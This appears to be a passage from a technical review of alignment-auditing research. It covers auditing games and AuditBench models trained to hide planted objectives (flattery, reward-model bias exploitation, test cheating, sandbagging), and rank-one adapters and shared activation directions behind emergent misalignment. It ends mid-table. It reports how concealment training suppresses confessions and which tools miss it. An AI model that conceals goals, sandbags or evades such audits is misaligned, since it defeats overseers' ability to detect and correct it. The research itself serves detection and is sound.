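Nobody outside Anthropic could inspect the original target's internals. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a rebuilt version based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, together with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They used the same documents about the 52 biases but replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. The preferred answer was the one that exploited more of the biases relevant to the question.

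They then trained the model not to admit its objective. An automated questioner got almost no confessions in 100 attempts, even when it was given the objective. The two tricks that had worked on Anthropic's original model also failed almost completely, so this model resisted prompting better.

Sheshadri and colleagues next tried a sparse autoencoder that another company, Goodfire, had trained on the ordinary Llama model. They ran the rebuilt model on the prompts from its DPO training and added up each latent's activation, over all the prompts, at the token that introduces the assistant's answer. They then examined the 20 latents with the highest totals.

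A researcher finds out what a latent responds to by reading the passages where it is most active. Latent 30277, one of the 20, was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, wrote a number with needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. These habits are unrelated in topic, but all of them are on the list of 52 biases, which suggested that they might share a common mechanism.

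The team checked this against the planted documents, where the same latent was active on mentions of the Oxford study and descriptions of the biases. In the original Llama model, the latent responded mainly to chemistry and technology, and also to text about machine learning. Its usual meaning would therefore have given an auditor only a faint hint about reward models, and the connection came from reading the passages.

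The example illustrates the method, but it is weaker evidence that the method would succeed in an audit. The researchers already knew the biases, so they could recognise them in the passages, and they needed the training documents for the check that tied the latent to reward models. They say they do not know whether the latent would have helped a blind team. They also do not report steering or ablating the latent, so the model might exploit the biases just as often without it.

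An outside follow-up, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, compared the rebuilt model's answers when it hid its objective with its answers when it confessed. Forty-three SAE latents differed after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the differences came from the training, while others reflected patterns of wording that the original Llama model already had. The differences disappeared when the analysis averaged over whole conversations instead of the assistant's answers alone.

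### Agents replay the game

Human auditors can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an AI agent that can play Anthropic's game repeatedly from the same starting point. With chat, training-data search and interpretability tools, it found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to settle on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were important for finding the objective. These rates may overstate the agent's ability, because the team had also used this game to develop it.

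According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, those agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data but failed with one trained on text that lacked the Oxford documents. The first autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an index for retrieving incriminating documents, in which case an auditor who had the documents could have searched them directly.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in May 2026 with a new tool, the *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA. An NLA has two language models that start as copies of the target. One writes a description of an activation vector, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards descriptions that let the second model rebuild the vector accurately. The researchers trained an NLA and a new sparse autoencoder on general text that excluded the Oxford documents, then gave an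 agent different combinations of tools.

Agents could identify the root cause with only conversation and the NLA. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's output for the target's activations, and found that it described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any combination of tools. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

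This is the best evidence from the game that internals can replace training data, though it has weaknesses. The NLA started as a copy of a model trained on the Oxford documents, so its descriptions may draw on what that model learned from them as well as on the activation being described. The researchers also chose the layer because earlier work on the same target had found a latent for reward-model bias there. Descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and an auditor without that earlier work might well have picked the later layer. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rubric that credits evidence from internals, because they thought the old rubric undervalued reports based on such evidence.

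Agents also reached the same answer by searching the training data. Those that could search only the pretraining text often typed "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Also having the NLA did not improve their results. Agents with the full training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from later training stages and mostly searched the data from those stages.

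### AuditBench compares the tools on 56 models

Tests on a single target cannot show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a public set of 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and a matching set from Qwen3-14B. Each target has one of 14 hidden behaviours, which include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

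Each behaviour comes in four variants, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. *Transcript distillation* trains the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* uses 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model showed the behaviour. To teach concealment, the team collected conversations in which the model had confessed and removed the confessions. One method trains the model to imitate the edited answers. The other, called KTO, also penalises the original confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before concealment training and about 2% after KTO. For transcript-trained models, the rate fell from about 9% to 1%.

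The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In each run it could chat with the target and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. It did 16 runs per target with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools used a second model to write a varied batch of up to 100 prompts and returned all the target's replies. These tools raised the success rate to 58.0% when the target continued plain text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages, and 51.6% when the tool dictated the first words of its answer. Without the second model, the three techniques did no better than chat. The agent seldom used them well, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The improvement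 therefore came more from the number and variety of prompts than from the techniques.

The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoder latents, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which converts middle-layer activations into word predictions) and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Their usefulness depended heavily on how the team had trained the target model.

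| Planting method | Concealment method | White-box tools on average, compared with chat alone | Tools that generate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9% against 40.2% | Text completion reached 86.6% |
| Documents | Imitation and penalty (KTO) | 3.5 points lower | Text completion reached 82.6% |
| Transcripts | Imitation | About level, at 33.5% and 34.4% | Modest gains |
| Transcripts | Imitation and penalty (KTO) | 3.8 points lower | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

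Text completion probably works so well on document-trained models because it resembles their training. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour may produce another one when it continues plain text. Hardly any method, black-box or white-box, helped on the hardest targets in the last row.

An extra tool can reduce the agent's success rate. Steering towards honesty lowered it to 22.3%, since the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued them. In other cases the tool produced a good clue that the agent did not use. One target cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the expected test answers. Its active latents included one for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a *tool-to-agent gap* and expect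 it may narrow as agents improve. Their ranking of the tools therefore applies to this agent, and a stronger one might get more from noisy activations.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, point out that AuditBench does not match how strongly its variants show each behaviour, so some may be easier to audit because they misbehave more. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that a tool's advantage on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. Since every AuditBench target has a planted behaviour, the benchmark also does not measure how often an auditor would accuse a clean model. Anthropic included two clean models in a blind auditing game in January 2026, alongside three that sabotaged work inside the company. A human auditor working with an agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither clean model, but the saboteurs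 had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

A later white-box tool did better on AuditBench. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes them describe what they have learned. An auditor attaches the adapter to a new target model and questions it. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. The lead over black-box methods is less certain than these figures suggest, because the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for one such method, text completion with generated prompts.

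### What internals added to prompting

Prompting was enough to find many of the planted behaviours. The AuditBench agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion through ordinary chat, because they appear in so many answers. Prompting also revealed a behaviour that the agent could not find with any white-box tool. One target model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. When a tool made this model write user messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked there. From these, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with the weaker concealment training. Most of the white-box tools read activations from 50 fixed, generic questions, which probably never triggered the special treatment.

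Access to internals made other behaviours easier to find. One target model, trained on documents, is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 runs when latents for AI governance and criticism of government pointed it to the right subject, and in 14 when it had activation oracles. Text completion with generated prompts, which doesn't use activations, led to success in 15.

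Cases where internals were indispensable are harder to find. The rebuilt reward-model target comes closest, since every prompting method its makers tried on it failed. When Shenoy and colleagues attached their adapter and asked the model 100 general questions, its answers disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, against 2 without the adapter. But prompting can also reveal a habit such as adding chocolate to recipes, if an auditor requests enough recipes. Prompting did not uncover the reason behind the habits, and neither did the adapter. For the original target, the NLA agents did find the reason without training data, although the simulated user and the unfinished sentence had also revealed parts of it. The failure of a few hundred prompts also doesn't prove that no prompt would work.

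A white-box tool may seem to help when a better question would have drawn out the same information. *Pando* (2026) controls for this by giving each method the same record of questions and answers. Its small models follow a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car, and explain their decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting matched or beat every white-box method. When they were false or missing, methods based on gradients, which estimate how much each input affects the answer, performed best. This is the clearest sign that internals can add information missing from the answers. However, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that training some of these models to answer only yes or no had damaged their ability to converse. Their failure to explain decisions may therefore be a side effect of training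 and a poor stand-in for deliberate concealment.

Access to internals doesn't guarantee success either. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a blind auditing game with five models, some of which deliberately performed badly on tests of their abilities. Jordan and Joseph report in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly with black-box methods and deception probes, and two after they could also fine-tune the models. Shenoy and colleagues later tried their adapter on two of the underperforming models. Some form of deliberate underperformance was reported in 33.0% of the answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't deliberately underperform, but the answers did not identify which abilities the models were hiding.

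## June 2025, broad misalignment from a rank-one change to Qwen weights

Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so the difference between a misaligned model and its original may consist of billions of numbers. In June 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by adding only a single rank-one adapter to an open-weight model. Such a simple change raised hopes that researchers could find out what had gone wrong by examining the weights.

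### How a rank-one adapter works

Each layer of a transformer multiplies the vectors it receives by weight matrices. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed in *LoRA* (2021), training changes only a term added to such a matrix W. The *rank* of that term is the number of independent directions in which it can push the layer's output. At rank one there is only one such direction. The added term is then s·b·aᵀ, and the layer computes

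y = Wx + s·(a·x)·b

Here x is the input, a and b are vectors learned in training and fixed afterwards, and s is a constant scaling factor. The adapter computes a single number, the dot product a·x, multiplies it by s, and adds that multiple of b to the output.

Suppose a = (1, −1), b = (2, 1) and s = 1. For the input (3, 1), a·x is 2, so the adapter adds (4, 2). For (1, 1), a·x is 0, so the adapter adds nothing. For (1, 3), a·x is −2, so the adapter subtracts (4, 2). The change is always a multiple of b.

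A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has about 26.2 million entries. A rank-one adapter for it has 10,240 numbers, 5,120 in a and 5,120 in b, which is 1/2,560 as many. A rank-32 adapter adds 32 such terms and has 327,680 numbers.

Training starts with b at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, the user can add s·b·aᵀ to W and run the result like any other model. Anyone with both the original and modified weights can subtract one from the other to recover the directions of a and b. Making the adapter and recovering these directions both require white-box access.

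If the adapter sits on a matrix that writes to the residual stream, b is a direction in that stream. The adapter in effect steers the model along b, with a strength, a·x, that is recomputed at every token. A researcher can find the passages where a·x is largest, as with a latent in a sparse autoencoder, and can separately test how adding b changes the model's answers.

A rank-one adapter's activity is easy to record but not always easy to interpret. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put rank-one adapters on seven matrices in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained them on worked solutions to reasoning problems. This gave 448 numbers per token. A language model judged that 22% of them clearly tracked one kind of text, such as the word "Wait", which made them about as interpretable as Qwen's own neurons. Attempts to steer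 the model with the learned directions were inconclusive, with little visible effect until the push exceeded 50 times the normal size of the activations.

A low-rank change can still be large. Hu and colleagues set s to α/r, where r is the rank and α is a constant the researcher picks. The rank-one misalignment experiments described below use α = 256, so s = 256. A common setting for rank 32 is α = 64, which gives s = 2. With the usual optimiser, raising α has roughly the same effect as raising the learning rate, so a rank-one adapter with a large α can change the layer's output a lot in a few steps.

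### Bad advice in place of insecure code

Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in several model families, in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and with a single rank-one adapter, according to *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026). *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) adds that the models ranged up to 32 billion parameters, and that the effect grew with size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Google's Gemma. In the best-known result, about 40% of a 14-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned, while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. These later accounts do not attribute the 40% to the rank-one adapter, so it may come from a larger one.

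For comparison, insecure code had given a rate of 4.7% in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Much of the improvement probably came from the training data. Turner and colleagues released three datasets of harmful advice written by language models, covering medicine, risky investments and extreme sports. Drake and Eberstadt call the advice datasets *overt* and the insecure code dataset *covert*, because nothing in the code answers signals an intent to harm. The medical dataset also includes a good answer to each of its 7,049 questions, so researchers can train a control model on the same questions.

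The table compares how strongly each dataset misaligned two Qwen models. Saxena trained rank-32 adapters, while Drake and Eberstadt changed all the weights. The last column is a separate rating of how openly harmful the training answers are, from 0 to 100.

| Training data | Saxena: Qwen2.5-14B, rank 32 | Drake and Eberstadt: Qwen2.5-32B, all weights | Openness of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 22.8% | 21.7% | 48.0 |
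| Risky financial advice | 40.0% | 13.9% | 53.1 |
| Extreme sports | 25.0% | 6.4% | 66.1 |
| Insecure code | Not tested | 0.1% | 38.1 |

The two columns of rates are not directly comparable, because Saxena's training prompts asked for the answer between two tags and Saxena's rates come from questions with the same request. Without that request, the rates fell to 0.0%, 16.25% and 2.5%. The financial and sports figures are also all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests about 80 answers per test. Still, the ranking of the datasets by effect depends on the model or the training method. More openly harmful data did not reliably have a stronger effect, since the sports advice was rated the most harmful but had the weakest effect of the three advice sets on the 32B model.

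### The claimed phase transition

The rank-one model also seemed to show when misalignment sets in. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition between an aligned and a misaligned regime, visible as a sudden turn in the path of the adapter's vectors during training. If that turn reliably accompanied the change in behaviour, a developer could watch for it and stop training.

In July 2026, Rao, Gong and colleagues re-tested this in *An Emergent Mirage*. They measured the turn in the same way. If v(t) is one of the adapter's vectors at training step t, the measure is the cosine of the angle between two differences:

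c(t) = cos(v(t−5) − v(t), v(t+5) − v(t))

When the vector moves in a straight line, c is −1, because the earlier and later points lie on opposite sides of the current one. A right-angled turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1, so a peak in c marks a sharp change of direction. Rao and colleagues left out steps where the vector had hardly moved, because the angle would then be mostly noise.

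The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-one adapter and α = 256, and, separately, with rank-32 adapters throughout the model. They used the bad financial advice because it had produced the strongest effect in the original experiments. To create matching good advice, they had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each of the 6,000 questions. One run trained on bad advice, then good, then bad again, and another used the opposite order. At intervals, they sampled 50 answers from the model to each of the eight standard questions and had GPT-4o mini judge them.

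The misalignment reappeared with both kinds of adapter. The models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, although a standard test of whether they comply with openly harmful requests gave no strong signal. The rank-one adapter changed direction sharply around step 200 of the first phase, but this turn did not line up with the misalignment rate. The later phases had no similar single turn. In those phases, the measure of turning rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse.

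Rao and colleagues compare the rank-one adapter's turn with misalignment rates that, according to the paper's labels, come from the rank-32 model, so the comparison is less direct than it appears. The later phases are stronger evidence, because the model's behaviour changed there without a comparable turn in the adapter. On this evidence, the turn is a poor warning sign, though it may still have coincided with the change in behaviour in the original run.

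Misalignment can still set in quite abruptly. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code with rank-32 adapters. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment stayed close to that of a control trained on secure code until step 8 of 40, then fell steeply. By that step the model had acquired 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code, which was also the average across the seven runs that ended in misalignment. The exact onset depends on the test, which counted a copy as safe if its difference from the control was not statistically significant and so could miss a small early shift. Because these results come from the models' outputs, they support a late onset in behaviour but do not show whether the weights change direction at the same time.

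### Realignment and the length of the answers

Rao and colleagues first found that training the model on about 40 examples of good advice sharply reduced its misalignment rate, and that a second round of bad advice did not raise it again. This looked like evidence that the misalignment was shallow and that good training protected the model afterwards.

However, the safe answers from GPT-4o were much longer than the bad ones. When the team repeated the training with safe answers of similar length, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a second round of bad advice could misalign the model again. The medical data showed similar trends. The paper does not establish why length matters. One possibility is that long answers contain more tokens to learn from, so 40 long examples provide more training than 40 short ones.

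Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. Their results support this more strongly for recovery than for the misalignment itself, which they reproduced easily. They also studied only one base model. Researchers running other experiments should match good and bad training sets in length before interpreting any difference in the answers or the adapter.

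### One layer, and sometimes one vector

Changing a single layer can be enough to cause broad misalignment, even when the training data is insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025), a blog post from the same month as Turner and colleagues' work, describes training adapters on one layer at a time of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers. The effect was strong at layers 21 and 41, moderate at layer 31 and almost absent at layer 51. Adapters of rank 32 generally had more effect than those of rank 4. The post gives scatter plots of the judge's scores but no misalignment rates, so its results are better evidence of where the effect occurs than of how large it is.

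The researchers next tried to replace each adapter with one fixed vector. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated text, took the differences between their activations at the trained layer, and averaged the differences that were most alike. Adding this average to the original model made it misaligned only after they multiplied it by 150 at layer 21, 35 at layer 31 and 20 at layer 41. At a matching level of misalignment, the steered model was less coherent than the fine-tuned one. They concluded that one vector at one layer captures only part of the change.

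In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied several cases in which models generalise surprisingly far from their fine-tuning data. In many of them, the LoRA adapter essentially added the same vector to the activations whatever the input. A rank-one adapter does this when a·x in its equation hardly varies. The vector pushes the model towards a general concept that helps with the training task. Because the vector is present in every conversation, it affects unrelated ones too, which would explain how narrow data can have broad effects.

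Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found a similar result for a model trained on insecure code. They asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct questions such as whether the code it writes is vulnerable. After the model was trained with a rank-one adapter on one layer, 85% of its answers correctly described its new behavior, compared with 82% for much larger adapters on every layer. A steering vector computed from the adapter's effects gave 76%, and one trained directly gave 87%.

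These results conflict with the blog post less than they seem to. A model's one-word description of its own code is a narrower behaviour than broad misalignment, and may need a simpler mechanism. The vectors also came from different methods, and training a vector directly tends to produce a more effective one than averaging does. In a companion study, Turner's group examined whether the vectors from different misaligned models point the same way.

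### How rank changes the outcome

Chris Cundy of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, proposed in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) that an adapter's limited capacity might be part of the reason it misaligns a model. An adapter with little capacity may be unable to learn a specialised skill for writing insecure code. It can more easily amplify something the model already has, such as a malicious character who would write such code, and this character then appears in other conversations. Misalignment should therefore peak at intermediate adapter sizes, because a very small adapter would learn too little to have any effect and a very large one could learn the skill without amplifying the character.

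To test this, Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three random seeds per rank. Performance on the coding task improved steadily with rank. Average misalignment rose to a peak near rank 50 and then fell, as predicted.

But the peak was only about 2%, and most of it came from two of the questions, one about making a quick buck and one about the model's wish. Some misalignment also remained at the highest ranks, which the hypothesis does not predict. Above rank 192, memory limits forced Cundy to store the model's weights at lower precision, so those runs differed in both rank and precision. The same limits ruled out training all the weights, which would have been the most informative comparison.

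Drake and Eberstadt made that comparison in July 2026, on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. After training on insecure code, 3.4% of all the model's answers were misaligned when training used rank-32 adapters, and 0.3% when it could change every weight. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both methods. The difference held across four more random seeds and in the version of the model without instruction training, where the rates were 1.8% and 0.1%. None of the learning rates or training lengths they tried made more than 1.6% of the fully fine-tuned model's coherent prose answers misaligned.

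Among the adapters, the misalignment rate fell as rank rose: 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Cundy also found a decline at high ranks, but found little misalignment at the lowest ranks. The experiments used different versions of Qwen and different prompt formats. Each of these rates also comes from a single run, and Drake and Eberstadt's own figures for rank 32 range from 3.4% to 5.1%, so only the overall decline is reliable.

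Even that decline depends on the model's size. On the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, training on insecure code produced at most about 2% misalignment at every rank, including rank 1. Yet Rao and colleagues reproduced strong misalignment in the 14B model with a rank-one adapter trained on financial advice. A rank-one adapter is therefore enough to cause strong misalignment only with suitable training data.

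### Why full fine-tuning may find another solution

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation of their result is similar to Cundy's. They propose that when training can change every weight, it builds a dedicated coding skill instead of amplifying a misaligned character. To test whether the overall size of the change could explain the difference instead, they added a penalty to full fine-tuning for moving the weights far from their original values. Misalignment stayed at or below about 1%, even when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning to write insecure code. They ran each setting only once, but the result suggests that keeping a change small does not make it behave like a low-rank one.

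They also computed a difference-of-means direction for misaligned answers and compared it with the overall shift in activations caused by training. After training on insecure code, the cosine between the two was +0.17 for a rank-one adapter and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning moved the model slightly away from misalignment. Full fine-tuning on secure code also gave a negative cosine, so the negative sign seems to come from the method rather than from insecure code. The positive shift appeared only with adapters trained on insecure code, and is better evidence for the explanation.

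Full fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, so low rank is not a general cause. Full fine-tuning of the same 32B model on bad medical advice gave 22.1% misaligned answers, against 1.0% after good medical advice. OpenAI's researchers also misaligned GPT-4o by full fine-tuning on insecure code, although the same method and data did not misalign Qwen2.5-32B. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may lie closer to broad misalignment inside GPT-4o, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure that.

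Drake and Eberstadt used the medical model to check whether a rank-one part of the much larger change made by full fine-tuning accounts for the misalignment. Any change to a weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one terms, ordered from largest to smallest. They kept only the largest terms of the fine-tuning change and measured the misalignment that remained. It rose steadily as they kept more terms and came close to the full rate only at 256, the most they tested, so the misalignment was spread over many directions.

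A rank-one adapter thus shows that training one direction can be enough to make a model broadly misaligned. It cannot show that ordinary training misaligns a model through the same change, because training restricted to one direction can only produce a solution of that form. In the one fully fine-tuned Qwen model that Drake and Eberstadt analyzed this way, training had produced a different solution.

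## June 2025 to 2026, whether misaligned models share one direction

Training a model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or insecure code can make it broadly misaligned. If each dataset changed the model's internals differently, an auditor would need a separate probe for every kind of harmful training data. In June 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues reported that models trained on different harmful datasets have nearly the same direction for misalignment, and that removing one model's direction from a second model makes the second behave better. Later studies found similar agreement among models trained on harmful advice, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) showed that the agreement does not hold when one of the models was trained on insecure code.

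### Extracting and comparing directions

Soligo and colleagues found each direction by taking the difference between a model's mean activations on its own misaligned and aligned answers. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) reused this method in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. As they describe it, a judge sorts the fine-tuned model's coherent answers into the two groups, and the researcher averages the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in each group.

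The result is one vector per layer. It captures every average difference between the two groups, so if the misaligned answers also mention money more often, the vector will point partly towards money. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, warn that differences in content or style can affect the direction. They use the direction to find relevant parts of the model, not as a direct measure of misalignment.

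To compare two models, researchers compute the *cosine similarity* of their directions, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96.

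Two unrelated vectors with 5,120 entries, as in Qwen2.5-14B, almost never have a high cosine by chance, although vectors with only two entries often do. If both vectors have length 1, a typical entry has a size of about 1/√5,120, so each of the 5,120 products in the dot product has a size of about 1/5,120. For unrelated vectors, these products are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they mostly cancel. The sum of D such products typically has a size of √D × 1/D = 1/√D, which is 0.014 here. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) gives the average size of the cosine as √(2/(πD)), or 0.011. A cosine of 0.8, or an angle of 37 degrees, is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence.

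### The 2025 result

Nadaf gives the most detailed later account of Soligo and colleagues' findings. The cosine similarities between their models' directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing the direction found at layer 24 from every layer of one model cut its misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it only at layer 24 cut the rate to 4%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other data with other adapter setups eliminated 90% of the misalignment in one and 78% in the other.

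The transfer result is stronger evidence than the cosine similarities. Two directions might be similar only because harmful answers have a similar tone, even if that tone plays no part in producing those answers. If removing the first model's direction stops the second model from misbehaving, the second model's misbehaviour must depend on something along that direction.

All these models were low-rank fine-tunes of the same released model, so the result does not show that models with different starting points, such as a Llama model and a Qwen model, represent misalignment alike. According to Nadaf, Soligo and colleagues also noted that finding one effective direction does not rule out a more complex representation with several dimensions.

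The vector b that a rank-one adapter writes also differs from the shared misalignment direction. The two are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.04, although that is about 2.9 standard deviations above chance. However, removing the misalignment direction from the adapter's update lowered the misalignment rate from 17% to 13%, and the resulting difference vectors grew more alike in later layers, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. Later layers apparently turn the adapter's output into something closer to the shared direction. If so, two fine-tunes could change the weights differently and still produce similar activations.

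### Further evidence from models trained on advice

In July 2026, Nadaf measured how the three published adapters for medical, financial and sports advice shift the residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The three shifts scored 0.90 on average on an index of how closely they agree, with a range of 0.84 to 0.94 across the 24 layers measured. Random adapters of matching size scored 0.11, and random vectors scored 0.014. The random adapters are the fairer baseline because the calculation leaves some correlation among three models even when they share nothing.

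Nadaf also tested whether training on one topic affects a model's preferences on another. Training on financial advice raised the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers to medical questions by 51 nats, and training on medical advice raised the same preference on financial questions by 11. A nat is a unit of log-probability, so these figures measure the probability the model assigns to fixed texts, not how often it would write such answers itself. Nadaf could test only this one pair of topics.

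Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the agreement extends to the parts of the network that produce the direction. They studied *attention heads*, the components of each layer that carry information from one token to another. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the three kinds of advice. For each copy, they put the output of one head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the layer 23 activations towards the misalignment direction.

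Three of the 368 candidate heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five in all three copies. If each top five were a random draw, the expected number of heads on all three lists would be 368 × (5/368)³, or about 0.001. The lists were not random, since every head on them came from layers 17 to 22, just before the layer the researchers measured. But three shared heads is far more than this clustering is likely to explain.

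They then reversed the test by replacing the output of each misaligned copy's top five heads with the original model's output at those heads. Each rate in the table is based on 16 answers to each of nine questions, and the last column shows the average for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | No change | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
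| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, but some misalignment remained, especially in the medical copy, so other components must contribute. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir gave one copy the outputs of another copy's heads, these had 59% to 119% of the effect of its own heads on its preference for fixed misaligned answers. They extracted the three directions only from example answers that the medical copy wrote, which may make the copies look more alike than they are.

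According to Nadaf, Arturi and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow fine-tunes on different tasks change the weights mainly within low-rank subspaces (a few directions each) that partly overlap. This overlap may have little to do with misalignment. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) derives a shared low-rank subspace for each layer of Mistral-7B from 500 adapters, each for a different task. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* reports an average cosine of 0.424 between adapters that differ only in their random seed, against 0.0013 between adapters for different base models. Much of the similarity between two fine-tunes may therefore come from their common starting point, so a claim about misalignment needs a comparison with adapters trained on harmless data.

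*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark from November 2026, looks for common structure in behaviour. It measures eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, in eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets. For each misbehaviour, it expresses the change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

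A rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5, because it is 40 percentage points out of a possible 80. The researchers subtracted each dataset's average shifts and applied principal component analysis to the 104 results. The first component explained 77.5% of the variation. All eight misbehaviours increased together along it, so a model that got worse on one tended to get worse on the rest. The second component, mostly deception, explained 9.8%, and the third, mostly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explained 4.1%.

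They summarised this as an effective number of dimensions, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

1 / (0.775² + 0.098² + 0.041² + …) ≈ 1.63

The number would be 8 if all eight components mattered equally and 1 if only one did. Randomly shuffling the misbehaviour labels gave 7.38.

This result supports a shared direction only indirectly. The benchmark measured no activations, and subtracting each dataset's average removed the differences between datasets that are at issue. The remaining variation largely reflects how strongly each model reacts to fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had a large effect on Ministral-3-14B and almost none on Qwen3.8-27B, and this difference alone would make the eight misbehaviours rise and fall together. The unadjusted results show more variety. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions, 68% differed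 by more than 0.20 on at least one misbehaviour.

### Insecure code points elsewhere

Li and colleagues extended the comparison of directions beyond advice, adding insecure code and a dataset of harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music. They also rewrote some datasets to change the format while keeping the content. For example, a medical question about eligibility to give blood became a request to complete a function whose inputs include whether the person has started a new exercise routine. They extracted misalignment directions from versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the Allen Institute for AI's open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct.

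| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
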